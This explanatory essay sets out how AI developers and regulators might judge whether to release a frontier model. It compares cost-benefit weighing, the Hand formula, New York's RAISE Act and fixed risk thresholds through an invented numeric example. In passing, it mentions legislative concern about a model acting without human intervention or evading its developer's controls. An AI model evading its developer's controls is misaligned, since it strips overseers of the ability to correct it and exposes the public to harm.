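# How probability of harm, severity and mitigation cost are combined when developers decide whether to release an AI system

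## What a release decision has to judge

Before a developer releases a powerful AI system, someone has to decide whether the risk is worth taking. That decision depends on estimates of how likely the system is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be, and what it would cost to reduce the risk further. The developer or a regulator also needs a rule for combining these estimates. Existing rules come from nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries, from economics, and from AI companies' own safety policies, and they can lead to different decisions on the same facts.

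The stakes are highest for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) think AI systems may eventually cause catastrophic harm, by which they mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The release decision is seldom a plain yes or no. A developer can publish a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, keep the weights and let customers send requests over the internet, or let only its own staff use the system. Delay, narrower access and extra safeguards are usually available, but each has drawbacks.

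### The safety case and its top claim

In many safety-critical industries, the developer writes down the reasoning behind such a decision as a safety case. The standard definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has adopted this definition for frontier AI. Developers approach model safety in different ways, and a safety case lets each of them fit the argument to its own system.

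According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases arose as an alternative to prescribed rules. Energy, petrochemical and transport firms used to show that a design was safe by showing that it followed such rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the system is safe enough, not just that it follows rules, and everyone assumes it is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

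One account divides a safety case into four parts (scope, objectives, arguments and evidence), with a sketch of what each might look like for a current model. The scope defines what the case covers, which in the sketch is a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free online account can use, with an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also allows for a year of improvement in prompting and in the software built around the model; once progress has used up this allowance, the developer must write a new case. The objectives state what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. The sketch has one objective, which is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million per year.

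The arguments link that objective to the evidence. The sketch relies on an "inability argument", which holds that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks the dangerous capabilities on a specified list. Evidence for the individual steps can include the results of capability tests, reports from outsiders who attacked the system to find its weaknesses, and forecasts of how capable later enhancements could make it. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

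Without the objective, the rest of the sketch would not support a decision. Test results can establish that a model fails at certain tasks, but they cannot by themselves show that the remaining risk is small enough to take. The phrase "safe enough" does not help, because it has very little content of its own. Buhl and colleagues use it interchangeably with the absence of unacceptable risk. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (2018), by a committee of risk analysts, Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, defines "safe" the same way. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is "not tolerable". These definitions do not specify which risks are acceptable or tolerable. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is safe therefore needs an acceptance criterion, which is a rule, fixed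 in advance, for when a developer may take a risk.

The British guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), which the Ministry of Defence publishes for its project teams, requires a safety case to document that all identified risks are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that takes into account the cost of further safeguards. AI has no such settled criterion. The objective could be a probability of a given harm, as in the sketch above. It could be a comparison, like the common requirement that a self-driving car be at least as safe as a human driver. Or it could be a stand-in for risk, such as a level of capability that the model must not reach. Regulators typically set the objective where regulation exists, but developers sometimes choose their own, and Buhl and colleagues add that reviewers should then assess that choice as well. This seems right,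 since a developer could argue soundly that a system meets an objective that is too lax.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety when hazards are numerous and hard to model. This is a serious objection to treating a safety case as proof, but developers still need a criterion for release. A developer who releases a model without a safety case still accepts some level of risk, but does not state what that level is.

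### How likely, how severe, how costly

A probability means little until someone specifies the event and the period. "A 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster" could refer to a year or to the lifetime of the product, and to ten deaths or a million. ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm into exposure to a hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a model that might help with cyber-attacks, these would correspond roughly to how many would-be attackers can use it, how often they attack with its help, and how often defenders stop the attack in time. A safeguard can work on any of these, as when identity checks reduce exposure or faster software patching limits the harm.

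Aven and colleagues distinguish two kinds of probability. Frequentist probability is the share of cases in which an event would occur if the same situation were repeated indefinitely, while subjective probability expresses a degree of belief. Giving an event a subjective probability of 1 in 10,000 means being as uncertain about it as about drawing the only red ball from an urn of 10,000. Most probabilities of catastrophic harm from a new AI model have to be subjective. Historical data are sparse or absent for rare and very severe events, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and analysts may have to rely on expert estimates, a method whose limits for frontier AI remain underexplored.

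Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Discrimination or the loss of a legal right is much harder to measure than deaths or financial losses, which causes problems for laws that cover both kinds of harm. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* describes this tension in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, where the word "risk" suggests something that can be calculated but also applies to risks to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgement.

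Mitigation cost covers the money a safeguard requires and any delay, lost usefulness or lost competitive position it causes. The last two are easy to overlook because they don't appear as expenses. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses will probably also block some questions from students and vaccine researchers. Removing hazardous material from the training data costs money and may, as Ziosi and colleagues note, leave the developer with a worse dataset.

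The developer also needs to know how much the safeguard would reduce the risk, because its cost is of no use alone. That requires a second estimate of probability or severity, with the safeguard in place, which can be as unreliable as the first. The international vocabulary of risk management, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces in full, includes a note that controls "do not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

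### What "combination" leaves open

The usual definitions of risk include probability and severity but not the cost of mitigation. The text of the AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk, in point 2, as "the combination" of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. ISO/IEC had used almost the same words ten years earlier. Under these definitions, cost can be considered only afterwards, when deciding which risks are tolerable. ISO/IEC list cost effectiveness among the factors that can determine this.

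It is tempting to read "combination" as multiplication. Multiplying gives the expected harm:

expected harm = probability × severity

If several outcomes are possible, the analyst multiplies the severity of each by its probability and adds the results. The total is convenient because the analyst can compare it with other figures and, after converting everything to money, with benefits and costs.

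Defining risk as a combination of probability and severity does not require multiplying them. The glossary by Aven and colleagues lists "the combination of probability and magnitude/severity of consequences" as one way to describe risk and expected consequences as another. Another is a list of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequences, which involves no multiplication. A description can also include a note on how strong the knowledge behind the numbers is. Aven and colleagues caution that expected values can be informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, "but not otherwise".

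The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as Ziosi and colleagues summarise it, lets developers express a risk estimate as a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, ranges of percentages and euros, or a full probability distribution. Because words like "unlikely" and "high" can't be multiplied, a matrix assigns a rating to each pair, and whoever draws it up can decide to rate a rare catastrophe worse than a frequent nuisance with the same expected harm. A developer can therefore claim to measure risk in the EU AI Act's sense whether it multiplies probability by severity or keeps the two separate.

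### Estimating a risk and judging it

Standards for risk management separate the work of estimating from the work of judging. Risk analysis identifies the hazards and estimates the risk from each. Risk evaluation takes those estimates and compares them with the criterion, to determine whether the risk is tolerable. Two people can accept the same analysis and disagree on the evaluation, because one of them tolerates more than the other. They can equally well share a criterion and reach opposite verdicts because they estimate the probability differently. It helps to know which of these disagreements one is having, since more testing can narrow the gap between two estimates but will not tell anybody how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society", which no test of a model measures. (Philosophers dispute whether even the estimating can be free of value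 judgements.)

In the process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria while planning the assessment, before it has any results. A developer who sets the criteria after seeing the estimate can, intentionally or not, choose criteria that the model already meets.

If the evaluation finds the risk too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the estimate and evaluation until the risk is acceptable or the developer gives up on the release. The risk that remains after the safeguards is the residual risk, which the public bears. According to the international vocabulary, residual risk "can contain unidentified risk", but an estimate of it covers only the hazards that somebody has identified.

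### An invented example

This case is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A developer is considering whether to release a model for one year. The release would bring $2 billion of benefit but carries two hazards. Hazard A is a 1 in 5 chance of $500 million of damage. Hazard B is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that kills 100,000 people. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, which puts both hazards on the same scale.

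The developer could also buy a safeguard against hazard B for $300 million. It would cut the chance of the event from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 but would not reduce hazard A.

| | Chance during the year | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 1 in 5 | $500 million of damage | $100 million |
| Hazard B without the safeguard | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 deaths | 10 deaths, valued at $100 million |
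| Hazard B with the safeguard | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 deaths | 1 death, valued at $10 million |

Without the safeguard, the two hazards have the same expected harm because hazard B is 2,000 times less likely than hazard A but, at $10 million per death, 2,000 times worse. If it occurred, A would cost a quarter of the year's benefit, while B would cost $1 trillion, or 500 times the benefit. The "10 deaths" in the table is an average. In any actual year, B would kill either 100,000 people or nobody.

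The safeguard costs $300 million and averts 9 expected deaths, which the example values at $90 million. With the safeguard, hazard B would still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the same catastrophe. The developer can release the model as it is, release it with the safeguard, or hold it back.

Real developers have only ranges for these figures, and experts disagree about the ranges. The example treats every number as known so that any difference between two verdicts must come from the rule rather than the estimates.

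There are four main candidate rules for deciding whether to release an AI system. A developer can add up the benefits of each option, subtract its expected harms and mitigation costs, and choose the option with the best total. A developer or regulator can set a fixed limit on the probability of a given severity of harm and refuse any release that exceeds it, regardless of the benefits or the cost of safeguards. A regulator can require the developer to keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next safeguard would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Or the developer can decide without estimating the probability of harm, based on what the model can do and how much danger it adds to that of models already available.

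## Weighing harm, benefit and cost in a single verdict

Under the cost-benefit rule, the developer chooses the option with the highest net benefit:

net benefit = benefit − expected harm − mitigation cost

In the invented example, holding the model back has a net benefit of zero because a model that nobody uses brings neither benefit nor harm. The other totals, in millions of dollars, follow from the figures already given.

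| Option | Benefit | Expected harm from A | Expected harm from B | Cost of safeguard | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Release with the safeguard | 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 300 | 1,590 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this rule the developer should release the model without the safeguard, because the safeguard costs $210 million more than the expected harm it averts. Many people will find this verdict hard to accept, because the safeguard would have made an event that kills 100,000 people ten times less likely, at a cost of 15% of the year's benefit.

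### Why merge the judgements at all

Defenders of the rule can point out that developers make these trade-offs anyway. Anyone who releases a model that could kill people has accepted some risk of death in exchange for something, and the rule requires them to state the rate of exchange. Buying the safeguard in the example means paying about $33 million for each expected death averted. A developer who declines to buy it because of its cost is valuing each expected death averted at less than that. Critics can dispute a stated figure, just as they can dispute the 1 in 10,000 and the $2 billion, but it is much harder to dispute a developer's conclusion that the risk is "acceptable" when no figures are given.

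The rule also gives equal expected harms equal weight, whatever their cause. The reason for wanting this is that money for safety is limited. Suppose a second safeguard, against some other hazard, would avert 30 expected deaths for the same $300 million. A developer who bought the safeguard against hazard B instead, because its worst case is more frightening, would on average let 21 more people die. This argument is strong when the money really would go to the second safeguard. It is weaker when the developer keeps the $300 million, which saves nobody. (Whether a rare catastrophe should count the same as frequent small harms is a dispute of its own.)

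Withholding a useful system also does harm. If a model would help doctors catch a disease earlier, some patients will die because the developer held it back, and a rule that counts only the harm from release leaves out those deaths. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI risk management in general neglects the risk of losing benefits unless the calculation includes them.

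### The Hand formula

The best-known legal version of this weighing comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying a cargo of flour, broke loose from a pier in New York and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller pierced its hull. The barge's attendant had left the evening before, so nobody on board noticed the leak. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat, but their crews did not know it was leaking, and it sank. A federal appeals court had to decide whether the attendant's absence made the barge's owner partly to blame.

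In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner's duty to take precautions depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

Hand used the algebra to make the idea clearer and put no numbers into it. He observed that the probability of harm (P) and its severity (L) vary with place and time, since a storm or a crowded harbour makes a loose barge more dangerous. The burden includes more than money, because a bargee has to go ashore sometimes and the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Hand ruled narrowly that, in a busy wartime harbour, it was fair to require a bargee to be on board during the working hours of daylight unless he had an excuse for being away.

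In the formula, P × L is the whole expected harm, but few precautions remove all of it. A more careful version compares the burden with the harm that the precaution would avert:

B < (reduction in P) × L

The two versions can give different results. If the safeguard in the example had cost $95 million, that would have been less than the $100 million of expected harm from hazard B but more than the $90 million it averts. Only the second comparison matches the cost-benefit rule.

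Hand's division of the damages fits the second version better than it fits his own formula. He saw no reason to think that a bargee could have prevented the barge from breaking away, because the men adjusting the mooring lines would not have listened to him. But a bargee could have called for help and kept the barge from sinking. Hand therefore let the owner recover in full for the collision damage but made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The missing precaution would have reduced the severity of the accident without changing its probability, so the most general form of the test compares B with the reduction in expected harm, whether that comes from lower probability or lower severity.

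The test gives the same answer as the table for hazard B. The safeguard would cost $300 million and avert only $90 million of expected harm, so the developer does not owe it to the public. The test seems to leave out the benefit of the activity, and nobody in the case asked whether moving flour by barge was worthwhile. For a new AI model, that question matters a great deal. The formula can include it by treating "do not release" as one more precaution, which averts $200 million of expected harm at a burden of $2 billion in lost benefit.

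### Reasonable care

In law, a person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care. Under the Hand formula, care is reasonable if it includes every precaution that is worth its burden.

American courts also often rely on customs and standards when they assess a duty of care, but custom cannot override reasonable practice, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues write in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). Their example is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. On this reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a missing safeguard just by showing that its competitors lack it too. Custom can still matter, and Hand left open the possibility that it should decide whether a bargee must stay aboard at night. Kierans and colleagues argue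 that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may already carry legal weight because courts can use them to judge what is reasonable.

Negligence cases usually come after an accident, when the loss is known. A developer has to estimate the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L) beforehand, and damages awarded after 100,000 deaths would come too late to help most of the victims. A legislature can require the weighing to happen before release by forbidding releases that create an "unreasonable risk".

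### New York's release test

New York tried this approach in the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, which barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk ...". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a specified kind of crime if a human did it.

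The act therefore set how severe a harm had to be, but it did not define "unreasonable risk". A court would probably have followed negligence law and weighed the risk against the cost of safeguards and the benefits of release, although it could also have read the phrase as a fixed limit on risk, regardless of benefit. Under the negligence reading, the developer in the example might well have been free to release without the safeguard, because hazard A, at $500 million, is too small to be a critical harm, and the safeguard against hazard B costs more than the harm it averts.

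The final version of the act no longer contains this test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's frontier AI law, which also relies on transparency and reporting. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that contains no ban on releasing a model whose risk is too high. Large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file before they deploy a model in New York, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details.

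New York's amended act requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they apply safeguards, and how they review those safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. If a developer does not comply with its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that wrote a cost-benefit test into its framework would thus have to follow it, but the act lets developers choose a different acceptance criterion.

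The older weighing still has a limited role. In its findings, the legislature states that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, though a finding does not by itself impose a duty. The act also leaves duties under other laws intact, so victims of a careless release could still sue for negligence where ordinary law allows it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, describes the act as a set of transparency, safety-framework and incident-reporting requirements, which take effect on January 1, 2027.

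Federal lawmakers may yet bring back a government power to stop a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted both this power and a duty of care for AI firms, in a bill that would override state AI laws. A duty of care would probably involve Hand's weighing unless Congress defined the duty differently.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, from October 2026, reports that Anthropic has been showing lawmakers a draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damages or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. As reported, this test does not include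 the model's benefits or the cost of making it safer.

### Who wants benefits in the calculation

Two proposals from around 2025 suggest that people who want benefits to count in release decisions do not necessarily want more releases.

The memo by Caputo and colleagues came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It discusses risk tiers, categories of expected harm that determine in advance what safeguards a system needs. The memo also sketches how developers could take benefits into account. A risk manager would first place the system in a tier, then ask whether its benefits outweigh the need for safeguards or justify releasing even a high-risk system. This order keeps the estimate of harm visible and prevents large benefits from lowering it.

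The memo handles mitigation cost separately, through what it calls a risk budget. Society decides how much risk is acceptable, and the developer can then choose any mix of safeguards that brings the risk down to that level. The memo's example, with arbitrary numbers, is a new way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests that costs $500,000 and makes it 10% harder to extract harmful help. Cost affects the developer's choice of safeguards but not how much risk the public bears, which makes this a more cautious use of cost than the one in the table above. The memo also describes an alternative in which a regulator requires certain safeguards regardless of cost, and it suggests protection against the theft of model weights as a candidate. This might work better while the science is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost and risk.

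Some much more critical writers also want risk weighed against benefit. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose pieces represent only the views of their named authors. They believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone creates artificial superintelligence at the field's current level of understanding. Their goals for risk management include estimating the total risk to society from a given approach and "halting any approach whose estimated risk exceeds expected benefits".

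Collman and colleagues compared this standard with the published safety frameworks of five companies, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the frameworks gave an acceptable level of residual risk or described a process for producing probabilities. They singled out Anthropic because it justifies its work partly by what that work teaches the world about AI risk, and has said that benefits should exceed costs. They wanted to see figures for both the risk Anthropic causes and the risk it reduces, but knew of no such analysis. They suspected that an honest accounting would show an unacceptable level of risk even with the benefits included.

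The running example shows how the same rule can lead to their conclusion. Releasing without the safeguard has a net benefit of $1.8 billion. Suppose the developer also considers the death of all 8 billion people alive, counting each death as $10 million, as before. If the chance of this during the year is greater than about 1 in 44 million, its expected harm exceeds the net benefit, and the developer should hold the model back. No test of a model could establish that the chance is smaller than that. But someone who wants the release can argue for it in the same way, by adding a tiny chance that the model leads to an enormous medical advance. The rule's result therefore depends on which outcomes are included, and the most extreme ones are mostly guesses.

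Collman and colleagues argue that sound engineering requires putting a number on one's uncertainty, even if it is a guess, which one can update later. They would welcome people calling the companies' numbers wrong, since critics cannot examine unpublished numbers.

### Who gains and who is harmed

A sum of gains and losses doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the example, the $2 billion might go to the developer and its customers, while the 100,000 people whom hazard B would kill might never have heard of the model. Someone who cites the total of $1.8 billion has not explained why those people should bear the risk.

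Economists usually reply that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but nobody can compensate the dead, and no AI company could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Nuclear power has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues explain that American law caps the industry's liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to it. This gets money to victims quickly, but they might lose more than they can receive.

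Such a gap also distorts the developer's own calculation. Suppose the developer in the example could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. Hazard B would then cost it an expected $5 million a year, while costing the public $100 million. The safeguard would save the developer $4.5 million, so a developer considering only its own accounts would reject it even if its price fell from $300 million to $10 million. The public would forgo a $90 million reduction in expected harm to save the company $10 million. The case for cost-benefit analysis therefore supports only a calculation that counts everyone's losses in full, and a company has more reason to count only its own. Caputo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to cut corners, and they want governments and public deliberation to settle how much risk society accepts.

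A better reply to the objection considers the risk before anyone knows who will be harmed. If hazard B threatened all 8 billion people equally, each would have about a 1 in 800 million chance of dying from it during the year. At $10 million per death, that is an expected loss of just over one cent per person, while an equal share of the benefit would be 25 cents. Everyone could reasonably accept that bargain, including the people who are later harmed. The reply fails to the extent that the benefits go to paying customers while the danger also falls on other people. An analyst can show this imbalance by reporting the totals for each group separately, or can adjust for it by giving extra weight to the losses of people who gain little, though someone must choose those weights by judgment.

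### Benefits that are hard to price

Caputo and colleagues think that the benefits of AI may be even harder to measure than the risks. AI affects productivity and growth indirectly, and one system's contribution is hard to isolate. AI will probably help with medical breakthroughs, but nobody can say how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer. It is also unclear how to weigh a rise in national income against expected deaths from a terrorist attack, or how much it is worth if conversations with an AI make people less lonely. Caputo and colleagues argue that benefits should count, but because of these difficulties they conclude that the standard should concentrate on harm for now.

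This difficulty matters less when the developer is deciding whether to add a safeguard that leaves the model equally useful, because the benefit is the same either way. In the example, the developer compares $300 million with $90 million whether the release is worth $2 billion or $20 billion. If the safeguard makes the model less useful, the developer has to value only what users would lose.

The benefit matters most in deciding whether to release the model at all, and even then a rough estimate can be enough. Releasing without the safeguard is better than holding the model back as long as the benefit exceeds $200 million, so an analyst who is sure it does need not know whether it is $1 billion or $3 billion. The decision is still difficult when the risk and the benefit are both large and speculative, as they may be for the most capable models.

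A developer or regulator that ignores benefits is in effect treating them as worth nothing. But a developer that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to be generous when estimating the scientific advances that might follow, and outsiders will find it hard to prove the estimate wrong. The benefit should at least be measured as the difference the release makes. If users already have a similar model, or will have this one in six months once it is safer, they lose much less from holding it back than the full value of what it can do. The proposal to settle the harm first and consider benefits afterwards therefore seems sensible, provided that the benefits do get considered.

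### The value of a life

Figures like the $10 million per death in the example describe what people will pay to make small risks smaller, not the price at which anyone would sell their life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avert one expected death. Analysts can infer such amounts from people's choices or ask about them in surveys. Caputo and colleagues mention both methods as starting points for finding out how much risk a society tolerates.

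Critics object that the outcome then depends on a contestable value per death averted, and in the example it does. The safeguard averts 9 expected deaths for $300 million, so the developer should buy it at any value above about $33 million per death. Holding the model back would be the best option only above $1.6 billion per death. For products used worldwide, a further problem is that poor people can pay less to reduce a risk, so a figure based on what each population will pay would give their deaths a lower value. An analyst can avoid this by using one figure for everyone, but the justification for that is moral and does not come from what people will pay.

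Defenders of putting a dollar value on averting a death can reply that every decision about a deadly risk implies one, even if the people deciding refuse to name it. A regulator could set one figure for all developers before any of them has an estimate to defend. Analysts can also leave the figure open and report that the safeguard is worth buying only if averting a death is worth more than $33 million.

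The value of a life also gets too much of the blame. The rule multiplies it by the probability, so an error by a given factor in either has the same effect. If the value stays at $10 million but the chance of hazard B is really 1 in 2,000, a safeguard that still removes nine-tenths of it averts 45 expected deaths, worth $450 million, and the developer should buy it. Two experts who agree on the value of a life could easily differ by a factor of five on the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

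## Setting a limit on risk that cost and benefit cannot move

The cost-benefit rule has no upper limit on risk. In the invented example, every extra $100 million of benefit justifies another 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. If the developer instead sets a fixed limit on the probability of a given harm, it does not release a model that exceeds the limit, however useful or profitable the model would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such limits risk thresholds.

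*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, decides which risks to allow. HSE says fixed limits rest on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. If a risk is above the limit and nobody can reduce it, it is unacceptable "whatever the benefits". HSE objects to relying on cost-benefit analysis alone because society regards some risks as unacceptable, either because the harm is too likely or because the consequences are too extreme for anyone to accept even a very small chance of them.

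### The case for deciding early

By the time a developer can estimate the risk from a finished model, it has paid for training and may have customers waiting, so it has strong reasons to find the estimate acceptable. Koessler and colleagues worry about this kind of reasoning in hindsight and think limits set beforehand may prevent it. A developer that committed to a risk limit of 1 in 10 million last year would have to visibly change its own rule to accept 1 in 10,000 this year.

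A limit also caps the risk that a release can impose on people who gain nothing from it, however much the developer and its customers gain. This doesn't make the release fair to them, because they still bear some risk for no benefit.

A limit also leaves fewer ways for commercial pressure to influence the decision. Someone who wants the release can sway a cost-benefit rule by raising the forecast of benefits, exaggerating the cost of a safeguard, or playing down the harm, but only playing down the harm helps under a limit. A rival's launch or a better sales forecast makes no difference. Keeping the benefits of AI out of the release decision is a real advantage because outsiders find them so hard to check.

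A fixed limit puts more pressure on the estimate of harm, though. Koessler and colleagues count this as a drawback of thresholds, since a company can exploit the uncertainty to produce the estimate it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and give each of them only one step to judge, so that they have less idea which answer would get the model approved. For a biological attack, separate people would estimate how much the model helps with the idea, with acquiring the material, and with each later step up to releasing the material.

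### Limits for one person and for many

Regulators of dangerous industries often set one limit on the risk to each person and another on the risk of killing many people at once.

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies from the hazard within a year. HSE sets the upper limit at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and treats a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, it takes the cost of further safeguards into account. For comparison, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year in the late 1990s. The Dutch rule for nuclear sites sets the upper limit at one in a million. ANVS's *Handreiking Niveau-3 PSA* (2020), the Dutch nuclear regulator's guide to calculating the consequences of accidents, applies this limit to an imaginary person who stays outside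 the site permanently and without protection. Many industries use the one-in-a-million figure, but it can be either the level above which a risk is forbidden or the level below which regulators largely stop worrying about it.

An individual limit does not reflect how many people an accident kills. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, point out that an event that kills one person and one that kills more than 100 can carry the same individual risk. If the danger from hazard B were spread over everyone alive, each person's chance of dying from it would be 1 in 800 million. That is 800 times lower than an individual limit of one in a million, so hazard B would pass.

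Societal risk takes account of how many people an accident would kill. Analysts display it on a frequency-fatality curve, or F-N curve, which they build in three steps:

1. They list the possible accidents, with the yearly chance and the death toll of each.
2. For each number of deaths N, they add up the chances of all accidents that would kill N or more people. The total is F.
3. They plot F against N and draw the limit as a second line on the same graph.

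The activity passes if its curve stays below the limit at every N. Suppose a plant has a 10 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, and a 2 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 100. Its curve is at 12 in 100,000 for 10 or more deaths, because both accidents kill at least that many, and at 2 in 100,000 for 100 or more.

HSE gives a single point for the limit. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which told staff how to assess major chemical sites and which HSE has since withdrawn, extends the point into a line along which F × N stays the same. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be ten times less likely:

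highest allowed F = 0.01 ÷ N

The Dutch nuclear rule starts at 10 direct deaths outside the site, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. For n times as many deaths, the allowed probability is n² times lower, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely:

highest allowed F = 0.001 ÷ N²

| Deaths in one accident | UK line, extended from 50 deaths | Dutch nuclear rule |
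|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

The plant with the two accidents would easily meet the UK limit and fail the Dutch one. Limits in other countries and industries differ just as widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. An AI regulator that wanted to copy an existing limit would have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

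These limits are also less rigid than the theory suggests. HSE calls its figures guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, allows for "exceptional reasons" to keep an activity that exceeds them, and says its individual limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. According to the withdrawn HSE guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. The Dutch government, according to ANVS, may refuse a licence to a nuclear site that exceeds the probability limits, but it does not have to. It must refuse one if the radiation doses from accidents the plant must be designed to withstand are too high.

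### The example under the UK line

On the extended UK line, the highest allowed chance of an event that kills 100,000 people is 1 in 10 million a year. Hazard B has a chance of 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times too high. The safeguard lowers it to 1 in 100,000, which is still 100 times too high. The rule therefore forbids the release with or without the safeguard, although the net benefit was $1.59 billion in one case and $1.8 billion in the other. To meet the limit, the developer would have to make the event 1,000 times less likely than it is without the safeguard, which it could try to do by finding a stronger safeguard or restricting access to the model.

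This extrapolates a long way from HSE's point, which is for 50 deaths, because hazard B would kill 2,000 times as many people. HSE considers its criterion directly applicable only to major industrial installations, and warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The result shows what a limit of about this strictness would do, but it does not mean that British safety policy forbids the release.

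The verdict is still fairly robust. If the limit were 100 times higher, hazard B would fail without the safeguard and be exactly at the limit with it. The verdict also does not depend on a precise estimate, because without the safeguard B's true chance would have to be 1,000 times lower than the developer thinks for the model to pass. Under the Dutch rule, B would be a billion times over the limit of 1 in 10 trillion a year. In practice, a limit that low bans anything that could plausibly kill 100,000 people directly.

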